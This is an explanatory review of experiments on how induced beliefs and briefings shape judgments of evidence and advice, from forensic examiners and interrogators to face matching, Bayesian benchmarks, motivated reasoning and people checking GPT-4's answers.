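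Expertise may not offer much protection against planted information. When van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) planted information about a mock crime scene, it influenced the impressions and behaviour of experienced crime-scene investigators and undergraduates about equally. Stewart and Kukucka describe this as the only direct comparison of forensic experts and novices. One experiment is not enough to conclude that policy experts and students are interchangeable.

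#### Giving experts a side

Murrie and colleagues (2013) led about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All assessed the same offenders from the same files. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

Random assignment caused this effect, but it may not have done so by changing beliefs. An expert who works for the prosecution may come to think that the offender is dangerous. But wanting to please the client, hoping for more work or feeling part of a team could also raise her score without changing her belief. The exclusion assumption therefore fails, and dividing the effect by uptake would be meaningless.

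The ministry could make this mistake if it told half its evaluators that they were advising a minister who supports licensing. It would learn how much loyalty to a client affects ratings, which is worth knowing but isn't the agreement effect.

### Crossing belief with the truth

Of these experiments, only the one with shuffled fingerprints compares the effect of belief with the effect of being right. Researchers have to vary both beliefs and the truth to make that comparison.

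Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, gave interrogators opposite beliefs about suspects in a staged theft. They paired 104 introductory psychology students, with one student in each pair playing the suspect and the other the interrogator. Some suspects had committed the theft and others had not. The researchers told some interrogators that most suspects were guilty and the rest that most were innocent. They randomly assigned the 52 pairs to the four combinations of guilt and belief, an average of 13 pairs per combination.

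The design has the same four cells as the licensing example, but with actual guilt instead of soundness and the expectation instead of the briefing.

Interrogators who expected guilt were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. They also chose more questions that presumed guilt, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They applied the most pressure to innocent suspects, possibly because innocent people keep denying the accusation and an interrogator who expects guilt takes each denial as resistance.

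The two groups of interrogators didn't judge identical evidence, however. An interrogator who asks "Why did you take it?" gets different answers from one who asks "What were you doing this afternoon?", so her expectation affects both the evidence she judges and how she judges it. Kassin and colleagues were studying this process, in which an expectation produces behaviour that seems to confirm it. They played recordings to neutral observers, who found suspects more defensive and somewhat more guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt. The observers had been given no expectation, so the difference must have been in the recordings.

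This is a flaw when measuring an agreement effect. Policy evaluators who can question an adviser might change the advice in the same way, by asking a sceptical question and getting a defensive reply. To measure only how belief affects the rating, a researcher has to give everyone the same finished memo. She could then run a second version that allows questions and compare the two to see how much the conversation adds.

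*Response to Kassin Research* (2004), published by the interrogation-training firm Reid, presents a critique by Pete Blair of Michigan State University and calls the research "essentially useless" because its authors don't distinguish an interview from an interrogation. Reid has a commercial interest in the answer. The objection may matter for whether the results apply to police work, where the students' lack of training is also a problem. It doesn't challenge the finding that a randomly assigned expectation changed how these interrogators behaved.

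#### Faces on security cameras

Curley and colleagues published accuracy figures for every combination of belief and truth, so the two effects can be compared directly. They recruited 195 people online. Each participant watched 36 clips, about five seconds long, of a man walking down a corridor. After each clip, participants were told that a "super-recogniser", a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces, had judged that the next photo matched the man, had judged that it didn't, or hadn't seen the clip or the photo. They then saw the photo and decided for themselves whether it matched.

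Half the photos showed the man from the clip and half showed someone similar. The researchers rotated the clips through all six combinations of photo and statement, so the statements were right exactly half the time and no unusually easy face could distort the comparison.

They report the average number of correct answers out of six. The following table shows these averages converted into the share of participants' answers that were "match".

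| | Statement said "match" | Statement said "no match" | Difference | No opinion given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same man | 83.5% | 75.5% | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Different man | 24.5% | 16.6% | 7.9 | 21.3% |
| Difference | 59.0 | 58.9 | | 61.0 |

Switching the statement changed the share of "match" answers by about 8 percentage points, while switching the man in the photo changed it by about 59. The statement influenced participants, but they relied far more on what they saw. The two effects add up almost perfectly, as in the invented rating rule. The statement shifted answers toward what it claimed by nearly the same amount whether or not the faces matched, and participants could tell the faces apart about as well as they could without it.

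Participants' average accuracy barely changed, from 80.5% without a statement to 79.5% with one, because the statements helped as often as they hurt. If participants had reacted the same way to statements that were right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 83%, compared with about 76% for statements that were right 10% of the time. The harm done by induced beliefs therefore depends on how often they are false, which the experimenter chooses.

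Most of the effect came from the "no match" statements. Compared with no opinion, they lowered the share of "match" answers by 5 to 7 points, while "match" statements raised it by only 1 to 3 points, which wasn't a reliable difference. As with the dinosaurs, an experiment that used only one of the two briefings and a control group could have been misleading.

Decision times are roughly consistent with the idea that people examine surprising evidence more closely. After a "match" statement, participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a photo of the right man and 3.5 seconds for the wrong one. After a "no match" statement, they took 3.3 seconds for the wrong man and 3.9 seconds for the right one, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

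Curley and colleagues don't report how much participants believed the statements, so we can't adjust the 8-point figure for it. Each participant also read 24 opinions, half of them false, and anyone who noticed the false ones may have started ignoring the opinions. Relying on a genuinely gifted person's opinion also isn't obviously a mistake, at least when the clip is hard to make out.

Curley and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that superior face recognition doesn't protect people from this influence. They gave everyone a standard face-memory test, but scores didn't predict overall accuracy in the main task, and in one condition people with better scores did slightly worse. A test that doesn't identify who is good at the task can't show whether being good at it helps. Also, only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser.

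Two earlier teams had found a similar influence on face matching. Fysh and Bindemann labelled pairs of faces with invented verdicts attributed to a recognition algorithm, and Howard and colleagues added invented verdicts attributed to another person. According to Curley and colleagues, the labels affected people's answers even though the researchers had asked people to disregard them.

Bressan and Dal Martello (2002) showed people photos of an adult and a child and told them that the two were or weren't related. Stewart and Kukucka report that people saw more resemblance when they believed the two were related, and that this belief had a stronger effect than the actual relationship did. This result differs greatly from that of the security-camera experiment. One likely reason is that family resemblance is faint and hard to define, while two photos of the same man have a lot in common.

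### Briefings that only partly worked

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 US adults to act as facial examiners. Participants compared a photo of a perpetrator with three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly picked out. They rated each candidate's similarity to the perpetrator from 1 to 7, then chose one candidate or "none of them". Everyone did this twice, with a different kind of briefing each time.

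In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score from the software. Similarity ratings followed the scores closely:

| Score from the software | Similarity rating | Share of those who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 0.6 standard deviations, but the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants chose. Participants apparently thought the candidate with a score of 98 looked more like the perpetrator, yet were no more willing to accuse him.

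In the other task, the researchers assigned biographies at random, and the pattern was nearly reversed. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had already been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. The similarity ratings differed only slightly (3.53, 3.22 and 3.14), and the overall difference was just short of statistical significance. But of the 84 participants who chose someone, 43 picked the man with the criminal record, 22 the man who had been in prison and 19 the Coast Guard veteran.

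The experiment can't show that stories influence decisions and numbers influence perceptions, because all the men with scores were white and all the men with biographies were Black. Most participants were white, and people generally find it harder to identify faces of another race, so the biographies may have had more influence because the task was harder. Stewart and Kukucka point this out.

The prison biography should have cleared its candidate completely, since he was in prison when the shop was robbed. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed "prison" and missed the dates. If so, the briefing made him seem innocent to some people and more guilty to others, and the average conceals those who moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Attention was certainly poor, as only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes when asked at the end to pick out the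 true statements from a list of six about the candidates. The researchers had planned to exclude the others but kept them after seeing how many there were.

None of the candidates was the real perpetrator, so every accusation was wrong. The experiment can show that a criminal record attracted false accusations, but not whether participants would have recognised the right man or how often a biography would have led them to reject him.

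#### A report on future risk

De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Justice at Risk?*, found no effect on several of their main measures. Courts in Belgium and the Netherlands often have a report on a defendant's risk of reoffending before they decide whether he is guilty. The report concerns his future behaviour, so it shouldn't affect the verdict. In three experiments, participants read about an assault with inconclusive evidence and a defendant who denied everything. The researchers randomly gave them a high-risk report, a low-risk report, or no report.

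| Share who would convict | High risk | Low risk | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 Belgian students | 79.3% | 70.2% | 73.2% |
| 236 Dutch students | 58.7% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| 75 Belgians eligible for jury service | 40.9% | 50.0% | 37.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The Dutch students and the potential jurors also rated how incriminating they found the witness statements and an identification from a photo line-up, and the report had no detectable effect on those ratings either.

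The results don't rule out a modest effect. Adding the three samples together gives a conviction rate of 68% with a high-risk report and 64% with a low-risk report, and the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 9 points. The sample of potential jurors is much too small to support a conclusion on its own.

A more basic problem with treating this as evidence that prior beliefs don't matter is that a briefing can reveal an agreement effect only if it changes the prior. De Beuf and colleagues checked whether participants remembered the risk level, which tests attention rather than belief. When they asked the Dutch students and potential jurors how convinced they were of the defendant's guilt, all three groups gave about the same answers. The high-risk report seems not to have made people think he was guilty, so they probably had little induced belief that could affect how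 they read the evidence.

The order of the material may explain this. Participants read the report last, so they may have made up their minds about the evidence before they reached it. De Beuf and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing both orders, but they also cite a study in which a defendant's psychiatric history affected ratings of evidence that people had read earlier. It is safer to give a panel of policy evaluators the briefing before the memo, as in the dinosaur experiment.

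The risk reports clearly affected how credible the Belgian students found the defendant's claim of innocence. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated it 4.22 with a low-risk report, 3.28 with a high-risk report and 3.50 with no report. The ratings with the two reports differed by 0.58 standard deviations. Most of that difference came from the low-risk report, which agreed with the claim and raised its credibility by 0.72 points compared with no report. The high-risk report lowered it by only 0.22 points. Disagreement had the larger effect in the dinosaur case, so researchers can't assume that either one always matters more.

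This result may be consistent with the others. De Beuf and colleagues measured credibility in the first experiment and ratings of the other evidence in the later two, with different participants and a differently worded report. A report may also affect how people see a defendant's honesty without affecting how they see a witness.

Of the 520 students who finished the first experiment, the researchers excluded 149 because they couldn't recall the risk level or failed other attention checks. Such exclusions can undo the randomisation, though the three groups ended up almost equal in size and similar in gender, field and year of study.

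### Hard cases and right answers

Induced beliefs seem to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (1993), Brewer and Lambert reviewed research on perception and concluded that expectations strongly affect what people perceive only when the input is weak or ambiguous. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies that found a similar pattern among forensic examiners. Case details influenced their judgements of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bite marks more than pristine ones, and inconclusive polygraph charts more than conclusive ones.

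In the security-camera experiment, Curley and colleagues randomly gave half the participants sharp clips and the other half blurry versions of the same clips. With sharp clips, the statement moved answers by about 6 percentage points and the man's identity moved them by about 64. With blurry clips, the statement moved answers by about 9.5 points and the man's identity by about 54. Participants relied more on the statement when the clips were blurry, but the difference between 6 and 9.5 points was small enough to be chance.

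Researchers choose their materials with this in mind. De Beuf and colleagues deliberately used a case with ambiguous evidence, because nearly everyone would reach the same verdict in a clear one. That choice makes sense for testing whether an effect exists, but it means the published effect sizes describe hard cases and shouldn't be applied to ordinary evidence, much of which is obvious. Policy memos about untested laws are probably closer to the blurry clips than the sharp ones, but no experiment described here used policy advice.

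Most of these experiments can't show how well people tracked the truth. Brewer and Chinn's students judged findings about a question that scientists were still debating. De Beuf and colleagues invented a case with no right verdict, and all of Stewart and Kukucka's candidates were wrong. The exceptions concern theft, fingerprints, faces and family ties, where a researcher can arrange or look up the correct answer.

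Logic puzzles also offer ground truth. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises, and varied both the validity of the argument and the believability of the conclusion. As Kaplan describes the results, people accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones and more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. The difference between valid and invalid arguments was especially clear for unbelievable conclusions. This suggests that people check an argument more carefully when they disbelieve its conclusion, which would make the agreement effect larger for invalid arguments than for valid ones. The security-camera experiment shows no such pattern. But Evans and colleagues used beliefs people already held, so their experiment doesn't show what an induced prior would do.

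Researchers have to use ground truth carefully, because a briefing can improve accuracy without improving judgement. If every statement in the security-camera experiment had been true and participants had reacted as they did, they would have answered 83.4% of the trials correctly instead of 80.5%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have reported that the statements helped, but participants would have gained accuracy by partly adopting the answers they were given, without getting any better at reading faces.

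Stewart and Kukucka warn that this can lead courts to count the same evidence twice. A jury that hears about a confession and an examiner's fingerprint match will treat them as two separate reasons to convict, even though the examiner may have seen a match partly because she knew about the confession. A ministry would make the same error if it showed its panel its own forecast about licensing and then cited the panel's ratings as independent support for it.

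## Is it a mistake to rate advice higher because it fits an induced belief?

The students who had read that dinosaurs were cold-blooded doubted a finding that suggested otherwise. This was not necessarily bias, because someone with good reason to believe a theory also has good reason to doubt a finding that contradicts it. An evaluator who trusts her briefing on licensing can defend her ratings the same way. If licensing probably works, a memo recommending it is probably right, and a memo opposing it is less likely to be. An agreement effect alone therefore doesn't prove that she has made a mistake.

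To see how large an effect she could justify, a researcher can compare her ratings with a *Bayesian benchmark*. This is the rating that correct use of probability would give, starting from her stated prior and the adviser's stated reliability. Suppose the briefing leaves her 70% confident that licensing works, and that the adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. In a hundred such cases, licensing works in 70, and the adviser recommends it in 56 of them. It fails in the other 30, and the adviser wrongly recommends it in 6. A memo in favour is therefore right in 56 cases out of 62, and by the same reasoning a memo against is right in 24 out of 38:

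$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 0.90 \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63$$

If the ministry asks how likely each memo is to be right, she should rate the welcome one 27 percentage points higher. But rejecting the unwelcome memo would be a mistake, because it still has a 63% chance of being right.

The justified gap depends heavily on the two inputs.

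| Evaluator's prior | Adviser's reliability | Agreeing advice is right | Disagreeing advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | 89% |

A stronger belief justifies a larger gap between ratings of advice that agrees with it and advice that doesn't. Koehler found that the agreement effect grew with the strength of the induced belief, which we'd expect from careful reasoners as well as biased ones. The gap should also shrink as the adviser becomes more reliable, so an evaluator who marks down an excellent adviser for disagreeing as much as a mediocre one is misjudging at least one of them, even if neither gap looks excessive on its own.

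The benchmark also depends on what the ministry asks. If it asks about the quality of the reasoning, the evaluator can still argue that flawed reasoning leads to false conclusions more often than sound reasoning does, so a surprising conclusion is a sign of a flaw she may have missed. This argument gets weaker as she checks more of the memo herself. In a logic puzzle that asks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the conclusion's believability is irrelevant, so any effect it has on her judgment is an error. In a policy memo, believability still has some relevance, because an evaluator can check the arithmetic but not every claim about how developers would behave.

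### Agreement as a sign of a good adviser

So far the adviser's reliability has been known, but evaluators usually have to judge it from the advice. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) points out that a rational consumer who is unsure how good a news source is will think better of it when its reports match what she expected.

To see why, imagine that an adviser is equally likely to be perfect or useless, where a useless adviser is right half the time. The evaluator believes with probability $p$ that licensing works. A perfect adviser will agree with her with probability $p$, and a useless one will agree half the time. The chance that the adviser is perfect is then

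$$\frac{p}{p + 0.5} \text{ after agreement} \qquad \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + 0.5} \text{ after disagreement}$$

With a prior of 70%, these are 58% and 38%. The evaluator has learned something about the adviser without finding out whether licensing works.

Starting from 50%, her opinion falls by about 12 points after disagreement and rises by only 8 after agreement. If her prior were 90%, her opinion would fall by 33 points or rise by 14. Disagreement has the larger effect because she expects it less often. In the dinosaur experiment, nearly all of the gap came from students doubting unwelcome evidence, but this pattern alone doesn't show that they were unfair to it.

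Even when each reader draws reasonable inferences, the results can be bad for all of them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, and this can leave everyone worse off, including the firms. The slant is less severe when customers receive independent evidence about what happened. Officials will receive no such evidence about licensing, so advisers on questions like it may have an especially strong incentive to tell them what they already think.

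### Do people actually reason this way?

Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested the argument with 307 participants, most of them students, at the Toulouse School of Economics. They guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. The jar held 6 green and 4 blue balls for some participants, and 7 green and 3 blue for others. Telling participants what was in the jar gave them a prior with an exact value, which a written briefing can't do.

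Before guessing, they received advice from a cartoon robot that was equally likely to be perfect or no better than chance. (Most participants also played a version with two robots.) They could then buy advice from the same robot before guessing the colour of a second ball. A correct guess earned 500 points, and advice usually cost 5. Participants didn't learn whether their first guess was right until they had made the second, so the only clue to the robot's quality was whether it had named the more likely colour. They played 15 rounds, with new robots each time.

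After the first piece of advice, the researchers asked 99 of the participants how likely the robot was to be perfect. The benchmarks come from the formula above.

| Jar | Benchmark after "green" | Benchmark after "blue" | Benchmark gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 green balls | 55% | 44% | 10 points | Not statistically significant |
| 7 green balls | 58% | 38% | 21 points | 4.8 points |

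With 7 green balls, participants thought better of robots that agreed with the prior, but by less than a quarter of the amount they should have. About half the participants didn't change their opinion of the robot's quality in response to its advice. In each group, more than a tenth changed it in the wrong direction.

Agreement didn't affect purchases either. With 7 green balls, a robot that has said "blue" is right about the next ball about 69% of the time, slightly less often than someone who always guesses green, so its advice is worthless. Advice from a robot that has said "green" is worth about 46 points. Participants bought from both about equally often. Depending on the version, between 22% and 34% of them always bought all the advice on offer or never bought any. The rest tended to repeat their previous round's choice if they had guessed correctly, even though the robots had changed.

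The participants did take the odds into account. They usually followed the advice, but they followed "green" more often than "blue", especially when the jar held 7 green balls. Bregolin and colleagues conclude that people used the advice to update their beliefs about the ball but mostly not about the adviser.

Participants earned money for correct guesses but not for accurate beliefs about the robot, so some may have answered 50% to save effort. Saving effort can't explain their purchases, which affected their earnings, though only slightly. Asking about quality may also have changed behaviour. Participants who were asked bought advice about 8 percentage points less often than those who weren't, but the participants who were asked took part in later sessions, so other differences could be responsible.

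This result somewhat weakens the rational defence of agreement effects as a description of what people do. If most people don't infer quality from agreement when the calculation is this simple, they may not do so when they rate a memo either. Bregolin and colleagues note that investors in Schoar and Sun's trial could have been motivated to confirm their beliefs about money, whereas people have no such motive when the beliefs are about green balls. But people may also judge advisers more naturally in ordinary life than in an experiment with robots and jars.

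#### Evaluators who learn the answer

People do better when they can compare advice with the truth. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023), 94 participants played either reporters or evaluators. The computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core. The core was the same colour as the shell if the ball came from an informative urn, while the two colours were unrelated if it came from an uninformative one.

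The reporter saw the shell and announced a colour, and earned more if the evaluator thought the urn was informative. Reporters who saw blue had to announce blue, but those who saw orange could announce either colour. The evaluator then saw the core as well as the report, estimated the chance that the urn was informative, and was paid for accuracy. These were the average estimates when 6 cores in 10 were blue:

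| Report | Core | Average estimate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Orange | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Blue | Blue | 54.4% | 50% to 66.7% |
| Blue | Orange | 35.4% | 0% to 50% |
| Orange | Blue | 15.2% | 0% |

The benchmarks for blue reports are ranges because they depend on how honest the evaluator thinks reporters are. Evaluators ranked the four cases correctly, though they overrated reporters who had wrongly announced orange. Once the evaluator knows the answer, whether the report fitted her prior no longer matters, so the benchmark for a correct orange report was still 66.7% when 8 cores in 10 were blue. The average estimate was 58.7%, almost the same as before.

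Meloso and colleagues paid evaluators for accurate estimates, used human advisers and revealed the truth. Any of these differences from the robot study could explain why their evaluators did better.

Reporters planned to hide evidence against an answer more often when evaluators were more confident in it, which illustrates the danger that Gentzkow and Shapiro described. Reporters chose in advance whether they would announce an orange shell truthfully. They chose honesty 49% of the time when 6 cores in 10 were blue and 37% of the time when 8 in 10 were. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by what they advise. Officials can do this for forecasts, but not for memos whose results nobody will observe.

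### Using the same prior twice

Even if an evaluator may think less of an adviser who disagrees with her, she can still go wrong by using that lower opinion to judge the same piece of advice. The jar with 7 green balls shows how. Before a robot has given any advice, it has a 75% chance of being right, because half the robots are perfect and the rest are right half the time. If it says "blue", the chance that the ball is blue is

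$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 0.56$$

so she should guess blue. She should also reduce her estimate that the robot is perfect from 50% to 38%, which makes it right about 69% of the time in future. If she puts 0.69 into the formula in place of 0.75, the chance of blue falls to about 49% and she guesses green. She has counted the contents of the jar once to judge the robot and again to judge the ball, and the double counting changes her guess from the better colour to the worse one.

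A ministry would double-count in the same way if it weighed its panel's scores together with the panel's opinions on licensing, even if every score was correct. It could avoid this by asking the panel for one final judgement that takes everything into account, or by asking only about features of the memo that members can check.

### Why conclusions don't reveal motives

An evaluator may favour a memo because she believes its conclusion or because she wants it to be true, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Andrew Little shows that we can't tell the two apart by looking at what people conclude. For every person influenced by a wish, we can imagine someone without that wish who starts from a different prior, uses probability correctly and ends up with the same beliefs whatever evidence arrives.

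Two invented evaluators, Anna and Beth, both report a 70% chance that licensing will work. Anna's evidence supports that figure. Beth's evidence supports only 50%, but she wants licensing to work, and this wish multiplies her odds by 7/3. Both now read a memo against licensing from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The memo should divide the odds by four.

- Anna's odds go from 7/3 to 7/12, so she ends up 37% confident in licensing.
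- Beth's odds should go from 1 to 1/4. Her wish turns 1/4 into 7/12, so she also ends up at 37%.

If the memo had supported licensing, both would have ended up at 90%. Asking them to rate more memos from advisers of known reliability wouldn't help, because their answers would match every time.

Little concludes that researchers can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how people with different priors respond to evidence, and can't rule it out by showing that a rational person could have reached the same conclusion. A calculation like the one at the start of this section therefore doesn't show that an agreement effect is free of bias, though the effect alone doesn't establish bias either.

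Assigning the briefings at random controls for the evidence and wishes that Anna and Beth already had, but we still can't tell from the ratings whether a briefing gave its readers a belief, which they then used correctly, or made them want one side to win.

#### Changing the order

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) make progress on this without artificial jars. Someone who uses probability correctly should reach the same final belief whatever order the information comes in. But if a wish affects how she reads the evidence, her final belief should depend on whether she acquires the wish before or after reading it.

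They used real US ballot propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties. In one experiment, they randomised which party's endorsements participants saw and whether these came before or after reasons for or against the proposition. Participants rated reasons that fitted the endorsements as more persuasive, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of bias. But endorsements had no greater influence on final opinions when they came before the reasons than when they came after, so the experiment gave no evidence of motivated reasoning.

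Another experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. The larger difference suggests that knowing their side changed how they read the information.

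The ministry could use the same test by having half the panel read the briefing before the memo and the other half read it after, and collecting ratings only once everyone has read both. If the agreement effect is 1 point when the briefing comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, order accounts for 0.4 points, which correct updating can't explain. The test doesn't require ground truth or a known reliability. But memory could also produce a difference, since people tend to remember best what they read first and last. The test also misses any error that is equally large in both orders.

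### Stating how reliable the sources are

To measure the full error, a researcher has to know the correct answer. She can tell evaluators that the briefing comes from a source that is right 70% of the time and the memo from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, then ask them for the probability that the memo is right. If they had no opinion beforehand, the correct answers are 90% when the memo agrees with the briefing and 63% when it disagrees. Suppose they answer 92% and 50% on average. Only 27 points of that 42-point gap are justified. The other 15 are error, and nearly all of that error comes from doubting memos that disagree with the briefing more than they should.

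That calculation would be wrong for evaluators who already had an opinion. Someone who was 60% confident in licensing before a favourable briefing should be 78% confident after it. Her benchmarks then become 93% and 53%, so a gap of 40 points would be correct for her. The researcher therefore needs to ask evaluators for their beliefs after the briefing but before the memo, and calculate benchmarks separately for each person.

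She also needs to ask evaluators, before they see the memo, how reliable they think the adviser is, because they may not accept the figure of 80%. If she asks afterwards, an evaluator who dislikes the recommendation may lower their estimate of the adviser's reliability, and a benchmark based on that lower estimate would miss an error it was supposed to detect.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark of this kind. More analytic thinkers came closer to the benchmark, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking made politically biased errors worse. If the same holds for policy specialists, a larger agreement effect among the more careful ones might reflect better use of the evidence.

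*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment in which the benchmark is zero. Participants gave their median guess for a fact about a political subject such as crime or immigration, so they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below it. A source that could be truthful or false then told them their guess was too high or too low. In the formula for the adviser's quality, $p$ is therefore 50%, and neither message should change their opinion of the source. Yet they trusted sources more when the messages suited their politics.

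This isolates wishes neatly by removing the prior, so it could show whether panel members want licensing to succeed, but not whether they give too much weight to a belief from a briefing. Little and Nunnari also point out that experiments with a known correct answer are less realistic, because information outside the laboratory rarely comes with a stated chance of being true, and a memo on licensing does not.

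### Telling evaluators about the coin toss

The benchmark is also zero if the researcher tells evaluators how their briefing was chosen. She explains that she has one expert's statement in favour of licensing and another's against it, and that a coin toss decided which one each person would see. An evaluator who reads that an expert favours licensing learns nothing new, because she already knew that one did and another didn't, and the coin toss didn't depend on whether licensing works. Her belief and her rating of the memo shouldn't change, so any difference between the two groups is unjustified.

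This holds only if the briefing states a conclusion without evidence. If it describes a trial in which licences reduced accidents, the coin flip determined whether she read about the trial but didn't affect its result. She would be right to take that result into account, and therefore to give a higher rating to a memo that favours licensing.

Suppose that without disclosure, the agreement effect is 1 point and the briefings move beliefs 60 percentage points apart. With disclosure, the effect falls to 0.3 points and the difference in beliefs to 18 percentage points. Ratings differ by the same amount per point of belief in both cases. The evaluators' mistake was to keep part of a belief they should have dropped, and they may have used that belief reasonably when they rated the memo. If disclosure had removed the difference in beliefs entirely but left a 0.3-point effect on ratings, the briefing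 would have influenced scores through something other than beliefs, and the exclusion assumption would be in doubt.

The form of the briefing probably affects how much of its effect remains. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Learning From False Stories* that false numbers hardly changed people's beliefs, while false stories had a substantial lasting effect. A randomly chosen verdict isn't the same as a false one, but a researcher who tells evaluators that the verdict was chosen by coin toss, and presents only a statistic, might find no effect on a panel that an anecdote would still influence.

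Disclosure also reveals to evaluators that the study is about influence. Some may overcorrect by marking down the memo that fits their briefing, which would offset the opposite error by others and hide it. A result of zero would show only that the panel can disregard a briefing it knows to be arbitrary. Its members might still give too much weight to a briefing they believe, so the researcher would also need the design with stated reliabilities to test for that.

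## What do experiments with AI output and AI evaluators show?

People who check an AI system's answer have usually read it before they start checking, so the answer acts as a briefing. To study the effect of this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

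Participants first estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They then read a long answer from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), and the researchers told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

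Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but were no more accurate than GPT-4. The half who also received tips from GPT-4 on what to look up got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the other half. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer kept rising during the research, even when the answer was wrong. But over the whole task they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they weren't simply copying it.

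Some of the rise was reasonable. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise her confidence to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} = 0.81$$

and she will sometimes do this for a wrong answer. But her average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, to 57%, because it drops to zero whenever the research exposes the error. Other kinds of evidence work the same way. If people know how informative their research is, we shouldn't expect their average confidence in false answers to rise.

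Participants therefore probably overestimated what their research could reveal. Many wrote that they had found nothing against GPT-4's answer and had taken this as support for it. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers and the researchers had not registered a hypothesis about confidence in advance.

Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so there is no comparison group that researched without seeing it. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on exactly the questions where the material online is misleading, in which case people who never saw its answer might have become confident in the same wrong option. To test this, a researcher could randomly assign half the participants to do their research before seeing GPT-4's answer. She could also show half the participants a case for one option and the other half a case for the other option.

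Recchia and colleagues describe earlier studies that came close to this through counterbalancing, which meant randomly assigning an AI system to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. A participant who always deferred to the system would be right half the time. Recchia and colleagues wanted to study the bias that people develop from knowing that a real system is usually right, and counterbalancing removes that reason to trust it.

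They suggest that other studies of *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to check AI systems more capable than the people checking them, could deliberately induce biased priors. Researchers would show judges the system's usual output first, to mimic the trust people place in such systems. This would make the test harder and more realistic. It wouldn't by itself measure an agreement effect, because output from a system that is right 75% of the time is also good evidence. Researchers would still need judges who saw the opposite answer.

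### What people believe about the adviser

The prior needed for an agreement effect is the judge's belief about the question, which changes when she is shown the system's answer. Telling her how often the system is right can also affect how she treats its advice, but it does so by changing what she believes about the system.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, randomised the second kind of belief. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photos of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An on-screen assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The researchers told 188 participants that the assistant was correct about 76% of the time, and told the other 189 nothing about its accuracy.

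At the end, participants who received the information thought, on average, that the assistant had been right 68% of the time, and the others thought 67%. The two groups also revised their estimates in much the same way. We can't conclude from this that beliefs about an adviser don't matter, because the information barely changed the average belief.

The briefing made participants more accurate. Those who received it were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the others. The figure of 76% probably raised some people's opinion of the assistant and lowered other people's, a common problem when a study compares one briefing with none. A study using two assistants with different real accuracies could give two honest briefings that point in opposite directions.

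The participants' beliefs about the faces mattered far more. They left their estimate unchanged in 79% of cases, mostly when the assistant agreed with them. When it disagreed, they raised their estimate of the chance of "over 21" by an average of 29 percentage points if they had put it at 10% or less, and by about 8 if they had leaned only slightly towards "under 21". But participants formed these beliefs by looking at the photos, so their priors were held rather than assigned, and nobody asked them to rate the assistant's individual recommendations.

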